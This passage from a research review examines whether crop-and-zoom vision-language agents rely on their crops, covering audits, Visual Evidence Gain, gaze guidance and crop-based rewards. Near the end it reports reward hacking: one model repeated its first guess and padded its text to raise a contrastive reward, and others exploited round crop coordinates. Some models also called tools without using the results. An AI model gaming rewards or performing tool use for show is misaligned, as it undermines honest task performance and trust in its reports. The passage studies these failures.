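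In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to color the reachable part of a maze a little at a time. In each round, the model receives the whole picture it produced in the previous round. After training on easier mazes, it correctly determined whether two points were connected in 99.8% of harder ones. A version that had to finish the coloring in a single round scored 54.4%, close to chance. They also tested whether the models could tell if the number of certain objects in a row of photographs was odd or even. After training on rows of up to four photographs, the step-by-step version scored 82.2% on rows of five, and the single-round version scored 48.6%.

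*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) provides more mixed evidence. Its recurrent networks received whole images and learned to set their own number of processing rounds. Using more rounds let them trace longer curves and solve larger mazes than those in training. Madan and colleagues point out that the networks' accuracy fell sharply as the images grew, and they take this as support for a local view.

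Bansal's and Lotfi's models, like FoveAgent-LSTM, apply the same small update as many times as the problem requires. A narrow view encourages this by hiding the rest of the image, but local processing or training on intermediate steps can have the same effect. A narrow view therefore isn't always needed to discourage rules tied to length.

Recurrence in the network's design isn't strictly necessary either. Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer to write out each intermediate state and to favor recent symbols, and it then made no errors on parity sequences longer than those in training. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, trained a vision-language model on full images of mazes up to 9 by 9 cells. It wrote only the path, cell by cell, and had a high success rate on only slightly larger mazes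 of 10 by 10. A model that writes down each step and reads it back is arguably still using recurrence, so repeated updating may be necessary even if a recurrent network isn't.

The sufficiency claim applies only to tasks that require a running state, since FoveAgent-LSTM did worse than the full-image model on visual search. Even for the switch tasks, the evidence comes from an agent that had ideal scanpaths to imitate and a label for every glimpse. An agent with a narrow view and a recurrent memory could also still answer "yellow" just because a question mentions bananas.

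Final answers may be enough to teach the updating itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an LSTM needed only 54 examples, labeled only with the final answer, to learn parity for sequences of up to 30 symbols. But those symbols arrived in order, so the network did not have to find them. An agent that must learn where to look, with rewards based only on its final answer, has a harder task, because visiting three of four switches earns no more on average than visiting none. Starting with images that have only two switches might help. Madan and colleagues did not test this, and they describe learning broadly useful fixation policies as an open problem.

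## Do models that crop and zoom use what they see?

Crop-and-zoom agents keep the whole image throughout, so their answers don't have to depend on the regions they enlarge. Suppose an agent is shown a photograph of a food stall and asked "What is the material of the glove?", with rubber, cotton, kevlar and leather as options. It enlarges the glove and answers "rubber". It may have recognized the material in the enlarged view or in the whole photograph, or it may have chosen "rubber" because people who serve food usually wear rubber gloves.

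The glove question comes from an audit by Wang and colleagues, who tested six open models to see whether the crops they request affect their answers.

### Three paths to an answer

The audit distinguishes three ways in which a question and an image can lead to an answer:

- On the direct path, the model answers from the question and the whole image.
- On the path through the crop, the model requests a region, receives it, and bases its answer on what the region shows.
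- On the third path, making the request shifts the answer, whatever the crop shows.

The third path exists because a model's own words become part of the text it continues from. DeepEyes, for example, wrote that gloves for food preparation are commonly rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm the material. The researchers returned random colored noise instead of a close-up of the glove. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was indeed made of a flexible material and answered "rubber", without mentioning the noise.

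To separate these paths, Wang and colleagues turn off the tool, replace every crop in an attempt, or replace a single crop and keep everything before it the same.

### Turning off the tool and replacing the crops

The researchers turned the tool off by replacing the instructions that describe it with a plain request to reason step by step. They replaced the crops by leaving the tool on but returning random parts of the same photograph. The table shows accuracy on the 191 questions of V\*. For the last column, they made the models answer once the models had used up their 12 requests.

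| Model | No tool | Own crops | Random crops | Attempts that ran out of requests with random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
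| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 69.6% |

Thyme, which crops by writing Python code, made only about one request for every ten questions, so its stable score with random crops is weak evidence about whether it uses what it sees. DeepEyes made about one request per question, and its accuracy still barely changed with random crops.

A good agent could also have a stable score, because it would ignore an irrelevant crop and go back to the whole photograph. But DeepEyes's own crops didn't help it either, which is stronger evidence against it. Its accuracy on V\* was the same with and without the cropping tool, and on the other four benchmarks the tool lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.4 points.

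Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64 points when random crops replaced its own, partly because it kept requesting more. It made 9.1 requests per question with random crops, up from 2.1 with its own, and usually ran out of requests before it answered. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still scored only 36.6%.

Mini-o3 does not need its crops for most questions, since it scored 82.3% with no tool. The whole photograph usually contained enough information, but the random crops either misled the model or kept it from returning to the photograph. The content of its crops therefore affects its answers a great deal, although the right crops add only 5.5 points.

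The Qwen3-VL models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they had to answer, so much of the drop came from running out of requests. Qwen3-VL-8B also coped better with plain black rectangles than with random crops, which look like normal crops and are harder to dismiss. Its accuracy with black rectangles was 61.8%, and in the glove example it treated the rectangle as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

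### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention measures the effect of a single crop. The researchers take everything the model has written up to a request, add the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability the model assigns to each option. They repeat this after the request and its real crop, and again after the same request and a random crop. Each time, they calculate the gap between the correct option and the most likely wrong one:

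*g* = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

*Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) is the change in this gap with the real crop minus the change with a random one:

VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_random − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_random

The probabilities in this example are invented, and "rubber" is correct:

| When the researchers read the probabilities | Rubber | Leather | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
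| Before the request | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the request and the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After the request and a random crop | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The real crop widens the gap by 0.50. But the random crop widens it by 0.15 without showing the glove, so only 0.35 comes from what the real crop shows. If the random crop had also widened the gap by 0.50, VEG would be zero, even though the model zoomed in on the right place and became more confident in the right answer. A negative VEG means the real crop widened the gap less than the random one did.

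In the audit, the researchers averaged the result over three random crops for each request. They report these values for three of the models on V\*:

| Model | Change in the gap with the real crop | Change with a random crop | Average VEG | Requests with VEG within 0.01 of zero | Requests with VEG more than 0.1 from zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 13% |
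| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 29% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer after requesting a crop, but it showed 87% of this increase even when given a random crop. Wang and colleagues attribute that 87% to the act of requesting. It may also reflect how they measure confidence, because they take the first reading by interrupting the model when it is about to request a crop rather than answer.

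DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have nearly the same average VEG, although random crops affected their accuracy very differently. Most of DeepEyes's crops had no measurable effect, and a few had a large one. When the models were not already nearly certain of the correct answer, 73.5% of DeepEyes's first crops had a VEG within 0.01 of zero, compared with 16.7% of Mini-o3's. Mini-o3's average is low partly because its later requests contribute little. Its VEG fell from 0.104 for the first request to 0.011 from the fourth onward.

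Qwen3-VL-8B's crops could help or mislead it. Their average VEG was +0.28 when the model answered correctly and −0.20 when it didn't. In the attempts without a correct answer, the model still depended on its crops, but they moved it away from the correct answer.

### Four kinds of attempt

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort every attempt into one of four groups. In the first, the model requests no crop. In the second, *calling without looking*, it requests crops that don't contribute to the answer. An attempt falls in this second group if the gap was already above 0.95 before the first request, or if every crop had a VEG below 0.01.

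In the third group, *looking without planning*, at least one crop helped, but the model either kept requesting crops after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up all its requests. In the remaining attempts, called *calibrated*, a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

The table breaks down the attempts on V\*. The last two columns give the total change in accuracy from having the tool and how much of that change came from calibrated attempts.

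| Model | No request | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total change in accuracy | Part from calibrated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 points | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 points | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 points | +7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 points | +3.3 |

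A group's contribution is its share of the attempts multiplied by its average change in accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated attempts made up 20.9% of the total and were 36.2 points more accurate than its answers to the same questions without the tool, so they contributed 7.6 points. The other groups slightly reduced the overall gain.

Wang and colleagues call this "the illusion of visual tool-use". A higher benchmark score makes cropping look helpful in general, although most of the gain comes from a minority of attempts. The pattern is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B. For Mini-o3, attempts classified as calling without looking also contributed 1.9 of the 5.5 points. The researchers attribute such cases to chance differences between each model's separate runs with and without the tool. The numbers are also small. DeepEyes's half a point is one question, and Mini-o3's whole gain is about ten questions.

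Looking without planning occurred mostly in Mini-o3. In a larger set of 1,528 attempts, 38% of its crops covered less than 4% of the photograph, and in failed attempts it often shifted a crop slightly instead of searching elsewhere. All 20 attempts that reached the limit ended without an answer. An observer could notice much of this from the crops alone, because the scanpath shows repeated small shifts.

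Calling without looking is harder to detect from the crops, and the label covers several different behaviors. The rule depends only on whether some crop helped, so an attempt also gets this label if every crop made the correct answer less likely, even though the crops affected the answer. This matters most for Qwen3-VL-8B, because even the best crops in its incorrect attempts had an average VEG of −0.43.

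The same classification on 800 questions from HR-Bench 4K gave a similar result for DeepEyes. 85.6% of its attempts fell in the calling-without-looking group and 4.9% were calibrated. Mini-o3 again had the largest calibrated share, at 42.8%.

### What training adds

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis about rewards for correct answers would also explain why models look without planning, because a model loses no reward for unnecessary requests if its answer is right. They did not train any models to test the hypothesis.

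Ma and colleagues did train models, and calculated how much of the total change in accuracy came from the gap between a model's accuracy with and without the tool:

*S* = *B*_gap / (*B*_free + *B*_gap)

*B*_free adds up the changes in tool-free accuracy from its starting value over training, counting rises and falls alike, and *B*_gap does the same for the gap. If tool-free accuracy were 10 points above its starting value throughout training, and the gap 4 points above its own, *S* would be 4/(10 + 4), or about 0.29.

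The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been trained with this tool before, and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, which had. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it, so its advantage from cropping shrank during training. The ratio doesn't show direction, so 0.22 doesn't mean that the tool produced 22% of the model's improvement.

Ma and colleagues also ran the same training without giving the models the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then reached 64.4% accuracy without cropping, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL reached 67.8% after training without the tool and 68.1% after training with it. Training on the questions was therefore enough to produce this part of the improvement.

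To explain the gap, the researchers compared each model's answers with and without the tool. Having the tool can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, whether or not the model requests a crop. Even without a crop, the description of the tool in the model's instructions can change its answer. When the researchers included the description but blocked the tool, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL.

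During training, Qwen2.5-VL mainly became less sensitive to the cropping tool's description, while for Qwen3-VL, cropping turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool without mastering it.

Another experiment added a small bonus of 0.1 to the reward when a model cropped and answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL then cropped much more often, which corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong. This doesn't settle the hypothesis about rewards, because the bonus didn't depend on what the crop showed.

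The successful crops look better. After training, the models answered incorrectly without the tool but correctly after cropping in 269 cases. Two doctoral students and an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether the model had used the tool sensibly in each case. Both the students and Gemini approved 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 cases (63.4%) and 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 (93.0%).

A sensible crop doesn't prove that the answer depended on it, and the researchers did not replace the crops in these cases to check. But the models had failed on the same questions without the tool, so these cases are better evidence than a well-aimed crop alone. Shortcuts are more likely in the 30 Qwen2.5-VL cases that were not approved.

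### Shortcut, redundant crop or misread crop?

A low VEG alone doesn't show that a model took a shortcut, because the model may have already read the detail in the whole photograph. In that case, the crop was *redundant*, and the answer still rested on the intended evidence. A wrong answer after a good crop may instead mean that the model failed to recognize what the crop showed.

Changing the photograph as well as the crop can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model is asked to name the color of a blue glove, and food handlers in the training data usually wear blue gloves.

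| Explanation | Effect of a random crop on the answer | Effect of recoloring the glove in the photograph and the crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut based on typical gloves | None | None |
| Redundant crop | None | The answer changes to the new color |
| Misread crop | Varies | The answer may change, but often to a wrong color |

Wang and colleagues never alter the whole photograph, so their audit can't separate the first two rows. Both rows fall under the audit's direct path, which includes reading the photograph as well as guessing from the question.

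In the data for the calling-without-looking group, Qwen3-VL-8B was already nearly certain of the correct answer before its first request in 125 of 135 attempts, compared with 39 of 66 for Mini-o3 and 56 of 139 for DeepEyes. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's ineffective crops were therefore unnecessary. In most of DeepEyes's attempts, a crop could have made the model more certain of the correct answer but didn't.

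The text the models write before requesting a crop fits this. In about 58% of attempts in this group, the model stated its final answer before the first crop, compared with about 28% of calibrated attempts. The model could have taken that answer from the photograph or from a prior.

### What a crop adds when nothing in it is new

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, show that a crop is often useful even when its content was already visible in the whole image. They collected questions that three open models answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly after receiving an enlarged crop of the right region. A random region of the same size did not fix these errors.

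Enlarging a region spreads it over more of the small pieces that a vision-language model turns into numbers. It also removes the region's surroundings, and may reveal detail that was lost when the software shrank the image. To separate these effects, Ge and colleagues gave the models four kinds of second look, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The numbers the model had already computed for the region.
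2. The region without its background, at the same size as before.
3. The same pixels enlarged, which adds no visual detail.
4. A crop from the original image, with all its detail.

They assigned each error to the cheapest second look that fixed it, provided that the same treatment of a random region did not.

When the first view had only one-seventeenth of the original pixels, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. In one example, a purple object was visible in the small version of the region, but the model identified its color only after the same pixels were enlarged.

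New detail mattered most for reading text and when the first view was very coarse:

| Benchmark | Errors that needed new detail, first view with 1/17 of the pixels | First view with 1/4 of the pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V\* (small objects) | 23% | 12% |
| ZoomBench (fine details) | 41% | 23% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 50% | 23% |

These shares are upper limits, since some of the errors disappeared when the researchers enlarged the old pixels further. For objects, results were best when the region was shown at 6 to 12 times its original width and height. On V\*, two of the models gained 11 to 15 points from a crop even when their first view had the full resolution and the crop therefore added no new pixels.

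An answer can therefore depend on a crop that adds no information to the image. Whether the crop was redundant depends on whether the model, rather than a person, could already get the detail from the first view. The audit's measure of the model's confidence before its first request is a better test of this, as long as researchers can rule out that the model was guessing from priors.

Ge and colleagues gave the models the correct regions, so their results show what models can achieve with good crops, not with crops they choose themselves. When the models chose regions from the coarsest view, those regions covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. With those regions, 33% to 78% of the errors remained whichever of the four kinds of second look was used.

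### Correct crops that the model misreads

An agent can find the right region and still answer incorrectly. *PixelEyes* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "inattentional blindness", after the human failure to report a visible object. The researchers built Pinpoint-Bench, a test of 433 questions in which the target covers an average of 0.07% of a large photograph and the question gives no hint of its location. Human annotators marked every target, so the researchers could check whether any of an agent's crops included the target.

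| Agent | Crop included the target, correct answer | Crop included the target, wrong answer | No crop included the target | Correct answers in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-o3 | 174 | 166 | 93 | 192 |
| DeepEyes | 44 | 46 | 343 | 172 |

Mini-o3 included the target in 78.5% of its attempts but answered only 44.3% of the questions correctly. Nearly half the attempts that reached the target ended in a wrong answer. Judging Mini-o3 by where it looked would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

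DeepEyes shows the opposite mismatch. It gave 128 of its 172 correct answers without cropping the target. It may have seen the target in the whole photograph or guessed, and the counts don't show which. Qwen2.5-VL, the model DeepEyes was trained from, scored 39.0% without cropping, almost the same as DeepEyes's 39.7%. This agrees with the audit's finding that DeepEyes's crops contribute little.

The 166 wrong answers from Mini-o3 are an upper limit on how often it misread a useful crop. A crop counted as including the target if it contained even one pixel of the target, and Mini-o3 tends to draw large boxes, in which a tiny target may still be too small to read. Gong and colleagues also allowed only six rounds per question, and Mini-o3 used 5.29 on average, so some attempts may have ended before it could zoom in further.

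The researchers' own agent, PixelEyes, uses a separate program to outline the target and then crops tightly around it. The 4-billion-parameter version's crops included the target in 76.9% of attempts, about as often as Mini-o3's, but it answered more questions correctly (54.7%). Tighter crops may have made the evidence easier to read. Part of the difference also comes from the underlying models. Without any crops, the model PixelEyes started from scored 46.2%, compared with 39.0% for Mini-o3's. PixelEyes still answered incorrectly in 115 attempts in which a crop had included the target.

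Ma and colleagues checked by hand whether crops were good enough to support an answer. They examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered incorrectly before and after training without the tool, and still got wrong after training when it had the tool. In 99 of these cases, the model had requested a crop:

- In 52, it had cropped the wrong region.
- In 37, the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer, but the model's answer was wrong.
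- In the other 10, it had found the right region, but the target was still too small or unclear.

In another 271 cases, the model had not cropped the image. The researchers examined 100 of these and judged that it should have cropped in 82. At least among these persistent errors, the model therefore failed to look more often than it looked and failed to recognize what it saw.

In the 37 cases with a sufficient crop, it is still unclear whether the model misread the evidence or disregarded it in favor of a prior. Both can happen together, because a model that can't make out a glove's color may be more likely to answer with the usual one. As with the five-legged animals, researchers would need to check whether the wrong answers tend to be the typical ones.

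### Errors in the leading models

The models in these studies are small and open. Those in Wang and colleagues' audit have 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen family. Measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires access to a model's answer probabilities and control over the crops it receives. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini provide neither, so the researchers could not test them. These studies therefore don't establish whether the leading models of late 2026 ignore their crops as often as DeepEyes does or have stopped ignoring them.

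More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 leading models read images without cropping or external tools. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and at least one earlier model had failed each question.

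The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also used a stricter measure, the chance of answering all four variants of a question correctly four times each. On the purely visual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% by this measure, Gemini 4 Neon 77.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. Even rare errors lower this score sharply. If its errors were independent, a model that answered every question correctly 99% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 85% of the time.

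Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Another AI model assigned these categories by reading the responses, and a second one chose the same category in 84% of cases. The categories describe the mistakes, not their causes. A miscount could come from poor vision, a prior about the usual number, or something else.

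Extra reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-based tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones.

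## Can training make agents rely on the right evidence?

A reward for correct answers doesn't directly encourage an agent to use its crops, and the audit of crop-and-zoom models found many attempts in which the model requested a crop but didn't look at it. Researchers have tried to correct this by showing models where people look, rewarding relevant crops, and choosing training questions that require a closer look. Such training can change where an agent looks, what its answer depends on, or only how often it is right, and a higher score doesn't show which of these changed.

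### HINT and the irrelevant regions

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues described an early attempt, HINT, in *Taking a HINT* (2019). They used a soft-attention network that received all the regions of a photograph at once. They ranked the regions by how strongly a small change in each region's numbers would affect the score of the correct answer. They then penalized the network where this ranking disagreed with a human one, taken from the maps of sharpened regions in VQA-HAT. Human maps for about 6% of the training data were enough to raise accuracy by several points on VQA-CP, where the usual training answers are misleading. The network seemed to have learned to answer from the right regions.

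Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested this explanation in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (2020). They used the same training method but trained the network to rely on regions people considered irrelevant, or on random regions. Accuracy rose about as much as it did with relevant regions. For a question about the color of some bananas, for example, training could emphasize the wall behind them and still improve accuracy.

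The gain must therefore have come from something the versions had in common. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalty kept the network from fitting the training answers too closely. This helps on VQA-CP, where a network that assigns less probability to the usual training answer will do better even if it uses the image in the same way. A penalty that involved no image regions gave a similar improvement.

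HINT may still have changed which regions the network relied on, but the control shows that the higher accuracy was not evidence of this. These networks are now obsolete, but researchers can test any method that guides attention in the same way, by replacing the guidance with irrelevant guidance and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

### Gaze recordings for vision-language models

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) applied human gaze data to a current type of model. They recorded the eye movements of 58 people over 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. Participants could zoom in around the point they were looking at and mark objects they had already counted.

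The model they trained, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives the whole image and does not crop it. As it reasons, it writes image coordinates for each statement. These points resemble fixations, but they add no new pixels to the model's input.

To turn gaze into training examples, the researchers gave a larger model the image, the question and a list of one person's fixations, and had it write out the reasoning. They withheld the correct answer and discarded examples that reached a wrong answer. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the remaining examples, then used reinforcement learning without further gaze data. The answer determined 95% of the reward and the format 5%.

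The researchers varied how the examples used the fixations. They measured *gaze alignment* by drawing a blurred spot around each point the model cited and comparing the resulting map with an even one:

alignment = average over human fixations *h* of log₂(*q*(*h*) / *u*)

Here *q*(*h*) is the map's density at a human fixation and *u* is the density of the even map. A score of 0 means the model's points predict human fixations no better than the even map. Each additional bit doubles the typical density at the places people looked.

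| How the examples used gaze | Accuracy after imitation | Alignment after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, with fixations shuffled between trials | 55.8% | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
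| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Flexible guidance: fixations as suggestions, other places allowed | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 55.5%, with an alignment of 0.46. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

Requiring the model to explain every fixation lowered its accuracy. People look back at things because they forget them, and a model that imitates this can get stuck rechecking the same places. The shuffled version uses gaze from an unrelated trial, repeating the control that Shrestha and colleagues used. With a step for every fixation, the right person's gaze changed where the model pointed, but accuracy was almost the same as with the shuffled gaze.

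The flexible version did better on this control. When the researchers shuffled its gaze data, accuracy after imitation fell from 65.3% to 63.4%, slightly below the version trained without gaze. Matching gaze therefore added about two percentage points at that stage. The researchers did not repeat the control after reinforcement learning, and by then the flexible version was no more accurate than the one trained without gaze.

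Only the difference in alignment remained, at 1.15 bits per fixation against 0.99. This means that the density at a typical human fixation was about 2.2 times that of an even map, instead of 2.0 times. Predicting one half of the human fixations from the other half scored 1.97 bits, or about 3.9 times the density of an even map. Reinforcement learning raised alignment more than the gaze data did. Although it rewarded only answers and format, it added 0.28 bits to the version without gaze, whereas flexible guidance had added 0.13 during imitation.

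Sarch and colleagues also tested whether the model's statements matched the places it cited. For each of 1,500 questions, another AI model checked one randomly chosen point and the claim attached to it. After reinforcement learning, the claim was correct and the point was on or near its target in 74.9% of cases with flexible guidance and 70.5% without gaze. Two people who rated 100 of the outputs agreed with the AI model's combined verdict in 86% and 84% of cases.

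Gaze guidance changed where the model pointed and made its individual claims somewhat more reliable, but neither test shows what the final answer depended on. A model could point at a bar in a chart, correctly state its height, and still answer from the chart's title. Testing for this would require changing the bar and checking whether the answer changed with it, which the researchers did not do.

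### Rewarding a relevant crop

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the content of its crops instead of using human gaze. They first tested other models by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the question and each crop, and asking whether the crop clearly showed an object mentioned in the question. They called an attempt faithful if at least one crop did. Among correct answers on V\*, 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's were faithful.

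This use of "faithful" is narrower than the one in *VisFIS* because it describes what a crop contains, not how the model reached its answer. An attempt can count as faithful even if the model ignores the crop.

CodeV, the researchers' own model, crops images by writing short programs. Its reward has two parts:

*R* = λ_acc × *r*_acc + λ_tool × *r*_tool

The term *r*_acc measures whether the answer is correct, and *r*_tool is the average score that a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gives to the crops and other image operations. This model receives the question and the crop but not CodeV's reasoning, and it gives a low score to a large, cluttered crop in which the target is hard to make out. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so the answer counts for more.

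The earlier red scarf example shows what this reward can and can't distinguish. The table gives the rewards assuming a correct answer earns 1 and a crop can earn up to 0.5.

| Attempt | Bonus for any crop, if the answer is correct | Reward for a relevant crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarges the scarf, identifies its color, answers "red" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Enlarges a parked car, answers "red" because scarves usually are | 1.5 | 1.0 |
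| Enlarges the scarf, ignores it, answers "red" because scarves usually are | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Enlarges nothing, identifies the color in the whole photograph, answers "red" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Identifies the color in the whole photograph, enlarges the scarf anyway, answers "red" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Enlarges the scarf, misjudges its color, answers "brown" | 0 | 0.5 |

The model no longer gets a reward for enlarging the car, and it gets some reward for a good crop even when its answer is wrong. But a model that ignores a well-aimed crop can still get the full reward.

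The reward can also encourage needless calls, since the model that already knew the color received 0.5 for enlarging the scarf. To limit this, Hou and colleagues kept the crop reward near zero for tasks that don't require a search, such as some counting problems, and penalized only clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that changed nothing. The incentive remains for search questions that the model can already answer from the whole photograph.

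CodeV learned to aim its crops better than DeepEyes. Both models answered 84.8% of the V\* questions correctly, but CodeV gave both a correct answer and a relevant crop on 68.0% of the questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. On the larger images of HR-Bench 8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly but gave both a correct answer and a relevant crop on only 13.3%. By this measure, about four in five of its correct answers came without a relevant crop.

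Hou and colleagues tested whether CodeV used its crops by masking every crop it received on V\*, replacing it with noise, replacing it with a different part of the picture, or removing it. The table shows the range of results across these four treatments.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Next action changed | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel Reasoner | 16.8–39.7% | 2.6–18.3% | 1.0–4.2% |
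| DeepEyes | 2.6–6.3% | 0.0–0.5% | 4.7–5.8% |
| CodeV | 79.2–90.1% | 24.1–50.8% | 8.0–9.6% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. Its reasoning reacted to them far more than the other models' reasoning did, but more than 90% of its answers stayed the same when the crops were spoiled. With a spoiled crop, it often changed its approach and answered without one. On the 191 questions of V\*, CodeV and DeepEyes differed by only about four to eight changed answers.

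A later test makes CodeV's reactions harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues, who had found that DeepEyes described its crops less accurately as training went on, replaced each model's first crop with one centered on the target. For 87.9% of these crops, CodeV denied that the target was visible, and it often zoomed again. So a change in its reasoning doesn't show that it had read the original crop correctly. CodeV's reward may help explain these denials, because it depends on what a crop shows and not on what the model writes about it.

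Hou and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for correct answers, starting from the same worked examples. It scored 82.7% on V\*, two points below CodeV, and increasingly reasoned in text alone. Comparing it with CodeV is close to the matched comparison needed to test whether outcome-only rewards cause models to ignore their crops, but the researchers reported its accuracy and number of calls, not its response to spoiled crops.

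### Rewarding the effect of a crop

A reward can also measure whether a crop affects what the model writes next. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, built one that needs neither human labels nor a second model as a judge. They allowed the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single zoom per question. If its answer was correct, they assumed that the crop had been a good one, and created a wrong crop from elsewhere in the picture. They then compared how probable the model's own text was after each of the two crops:

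*r* = ln [2*P*(text | own crop) / (*P*(text | own crop) + *P*(text | wrong crop))]

If the text is equally probable after both crops, the reward is 0. If it is three times as probable after the model's own crop, the reward is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, and the reward is negative if the text is more probable after the wrong crop. The researchers calculate this for each small piece of the text, add up the results, limit the total, and give it a small weight relative to the reward for the answer.

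The comparison resembles Visual Evidence Gain, but it covers all the text after the crop, not just the answer, and a model can exploit this difference. For one test photograph, the question was "What color is the backpack carried by the man wearing a yellow shirt?" The correct answer was blue. A model trained only with wrong crops far from its own wrote that the man was facing the camera and that the backpack on his back was clearly visible and black. It then enlarged about a fifth of the picture, although the target covered 0.2% of it, and wrote that the enlarged image showed a black backpack.

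This model had decided on its answer before it zoomed, and Helm and Gurevych never saw a crop change its first guess. Yet its training had rewarded this behavior. When the wrong crop comes from a distant part of the picture, almost any remark about the man is more probable after the model's own crop than after the wrong one. The model could therefore raise its reward by repeating words from its first guess, or by writing more, since the reward is summed over the text.

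To address this, the researchers used a curriculum that gradually made the comparison harder. For the first 30% of training, the two crops did not overlap. The overlap then grew until the crops shared 17.5% of the area they covered together, so the text had to fit a more precise region. The model trained this way enlarged less than 1% of the backpack photograph and answered "blue". Accuracy was sensitive to the final overlap, though. At 20%, the average on four benchmarks was 65.5% instead of 75.4%.

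Two other models, InternVL 3.5 and Gemma 4, earned the reward in a different way. They requested crops with round coordinates, such as 100, 100, 400, 400, whereas the wrong crops had irregular coordinates, so the models could tell the two apart by the numbers in the request without using the picture. Helm and Gurevych prevented this by keeping the request the same and changing only the picture it returned.

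The table compares the contrastive reward with a small fixed bonus, like the one in DeepEyes, for zooming and answering correctly. "Further training" means additional training on difficult search questions, with rewards only for correct answers. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | With zooming | Without zooming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No zoom tool | – | 72.6% |
| Fixed bonus | 74.8% | 73.5% |
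| Contrastive reward | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| No zoom tool, further training | – | 71.8% |
| Fixed bonus, further training | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| Contrastive reward, further training | 77.1% | 74.0% |

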